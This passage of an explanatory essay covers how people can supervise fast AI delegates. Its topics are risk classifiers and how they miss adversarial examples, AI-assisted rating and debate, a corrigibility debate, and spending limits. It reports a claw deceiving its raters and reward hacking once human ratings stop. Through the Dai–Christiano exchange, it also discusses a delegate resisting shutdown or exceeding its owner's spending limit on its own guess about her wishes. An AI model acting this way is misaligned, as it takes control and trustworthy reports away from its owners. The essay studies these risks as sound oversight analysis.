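Part of the supervision came from the agent itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. These questions are useful, but they can't catch a mistake that the agent makes confidently.

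### Who decides what people see?

The nurse could ask software to score every action for risk and show her only the 20 with the highest scores. Suppose those 20 include eight of the day's ten mistakes. She would learn far more in the same 20 minutes than she would from a random sample.

But she would never see the other two. Perhaps the software gives high scores to large payments, and these two mistakes are messages in which the delegate gives up a position she cares about. If she instead checked the 15 highest scores and five random actions, and the top 15 still included the same eight mistakes, she would have a 1 percent chance each day of finding one of the hidden two, or about 64 percent over 100 days. This is slow, but a list based only on the scores would never show her the mistakes the software misses.

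Anthropic has made a similar change in Claude Code. Since August 2026, new sessions on most of its subscription plans have started in a mode where a program called a classifier sorts actions into safe and risky and blocks the risky ones. In the experiment with the dangerous commands, the classifier blocked 89.0 percent of them, including 800 that testers approved. Testers stopped only 6 that the classifier allowed, so using both checks would have raised the share blocked to 89.6 percent.

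So on these commands, a human check added almost nothing to the automatic one. Users now depend on the classifier and have less reason to look at anything it passes. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with artificial examples designed to fool it. The classifier missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to systems in use.

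Whoever runs the scoring software therefore has some authority over the delegate. If the delegate's supplier also assigns the scores, it can hide a problem by giving it a low score. Even an honest supplier may use the same model for both jobs, and the scoring software might then make the same mistakes as the delegate, much as the American command centers in 1979 all showed the same false attack. Residents would be safer if another company scored the actions, or if the town ran its own scoring software.

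### Can AI systems supervise delegates?

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo argue that people will need AI help to supervise AI delegates. They want delegates that carry out tasks on request but have no lasting goals beyond them. Such a delegate should never do anything its owner has explicitly forbidden, although it might refuse an order to do something illegal.

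They propose that users keep rating their delegates' behavior and that developers train later systems on these ratings. A user could mark down an action that went beyond her instructions even if she liked the result. Whether an action went beyond her instructions is easier to judge than whether it was wise. The nurse can tell in seconds whether she authorized a payment, but she might need a week to find out whether the town needed the pump it bought.

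A system trained to get good ratings may learn to deceive the people who give them. In one experiment, people rated a robotic claw on whether it grasped a ball. The claw learned to move between the camera and the ball so that it only seemed to hold the ball. A delegate trained on its owner's approval might similarly learn to write reassuring reports.

Tallinn and Ngo describe tools that can extend human judgment, such as a model that learns to predict how people would rate an action and then rates millions of others. In experiments, this worked only while people kept supplying new ratings. When they stopped, the AI systems found behavior that scored well but that nobody wanted. The nurse's few daily checks would therefore also keep correcting the software that checks everything else.

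Alternatively, AI delegates can supervise other delegates. In a method called *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite conclusions and a person decides which argument is stronger. One might argue that a bid fits the nurse's mandate while the other argues that it doesn't. She would read two short arguments instead of the hundreds of messages behind the bid.

Debate works if the critic can find the flaw in a misleading argument and the human judge can recognize that the critic is right. Tallinn and Ngo present it as promising but unproven. The judge also needs time to read the arguments, so the nurse could use debate on a few decisions a day but not on 1,000.

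### Should a delegate obey a mistaken owner?

All these methods assume that a delegate should accept correction from its owner, a property that AI researchers call *corrigibility*. Under Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, people could match a rival AI system's strategies. Wei Dai replied that corrigibility could make a delegate lose to such a rival.

Dai pointed out that people make many mistakes in pursuing what they want. An AI that defers to these mistakes will do worse than one that works out its user's true goals and plans how to achieve them with superhuman skill. The difference grows when rival systems are looking for human errors to exploit. He gave the example of someone playing chess against a superhuman program. The player may know that the program is getting better positions, but that won't help unless he lets an AI of his own choose his moves.

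Christiano replied that he meant an AI that serves its user's *preferences on reflection*, roughly what she would want if she had thought the matter through, rather than one that follows every passing instruction. If she wanted to start a car company just because she had heard that they were profitable, the AI's goal would be closer to making her money while keeping her in control of the company and its profits. If rivals were gathering a resource that would matter later, she would want her AI to gather it too, even if she hadn't thought of it.

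Dai then suggested that the AI might resist if she tried to switch it off, because it might believe that on reflection she would want it to keep running. Christiano agreed that an AI serving someone's reflective preferences need not always accept correction, but said people might want to require it to as a safeguard. Dai also doubted that an AI could reliably learn how a person would want to reflect, or whose reflection it should follow.

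Suppose the nurse's mandate forbids any bid above $5 million, and the firm offers $5.1 million. An obedient delegate stops. A delegate that serves her preferences on reflection might support a bid of $5.2 million, concluding that she would raise the limit because she set it before she knew about a drought forecast. If that conclusion is right, the obedient delegate has lost the town its wells because of her mistake. If it is wrong, the second delegate has committed her to spending money she deliberately refused to spend.

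Dai doesn't show how often obedience would be this expensive. The limit might be a mistake in one sale out of 100, and a delegate that could ask the nurse within an hour would avoid most of the loss. Christiano doesn't explain how the nurse could check a claim about what she would want after thinking longer. If she has to think longer before she can overrule the claim, the delegate has real authority until she finishes.

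A delegate could sometimes use its guess to give the residents time to decide. It might pay $10,000 for an *option*, a contract that lets the town buy the wells at a fixed price within ten days. The nurse and her neighbors can then raise the limit and buy if they agree with the delegate's reasoning, or lose $10,000 instead of $5.2 million if they don't. But the seller has to be willing to sell an option, and the residents have to allow for it in the mandate beforehand.

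### When does control survive?

People can keep control of a fast delegate if they limit its mandate, most of its actions are reversible, and a person decides on the ones that aren't.

A useful mandate limits the total as well as each step. If the nurse's delegate can spend up to $20 at a time, 1,000 small payments could cost her $20,000 in a day. A monthly limit of $100 would prevent that without slowing any single payment. The same applies to concessions. A delegate that gives up 50 minor points a day leaves her with 1,500 to review at the end of the month, even if she could take back each one.

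Actions also have to stay reversible for longer than their owner takes to notice and respond. The nurse could shorten her nine days by asking for a same-day message whenever the delegate takes an action that becomes irreversible within a week.

Tomašev and colleagues recommend stricter limits on irreversible tasks, such as trading shares or sending an email to an outsider, than on reversible ones, such as drafting the email. This may leave people with a manageable number of decisions. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of agents' actions in the sample from its public interface were irreversible. At that rate, the owner of a delegate that takes 1,000 actions a day would have eight to review, few enough to think about each one properly.

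That estimate comes from Claude's own classification of the actions, and about half of them were software work, where people can often restore an earlier version. A delegate that trades property or casts binding votes would face irreversible decisions more often. The software that sorts the nurse's actions could also miss some irreversible ones. If it misses one in ten, her delegate takes almost one irreversible action every day without asking.

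A population can sometimes combine a fast delegate with a slow human decision. The residents' delegates could bid for the wells within minutes, and the bid would become binding only if a majority of the 100 voters ratified it. The seller might prefer an unconditional offer, though, so the town may have to pay somewhat more to keep the final decision.

This stops working if the firm can complete the purchase in an hour, because the voters wouldn't have time to ratify the bid. Without a legal delay or a standing rule, they would have to either let their delegates spend the $5 million without asking or lose the wells.
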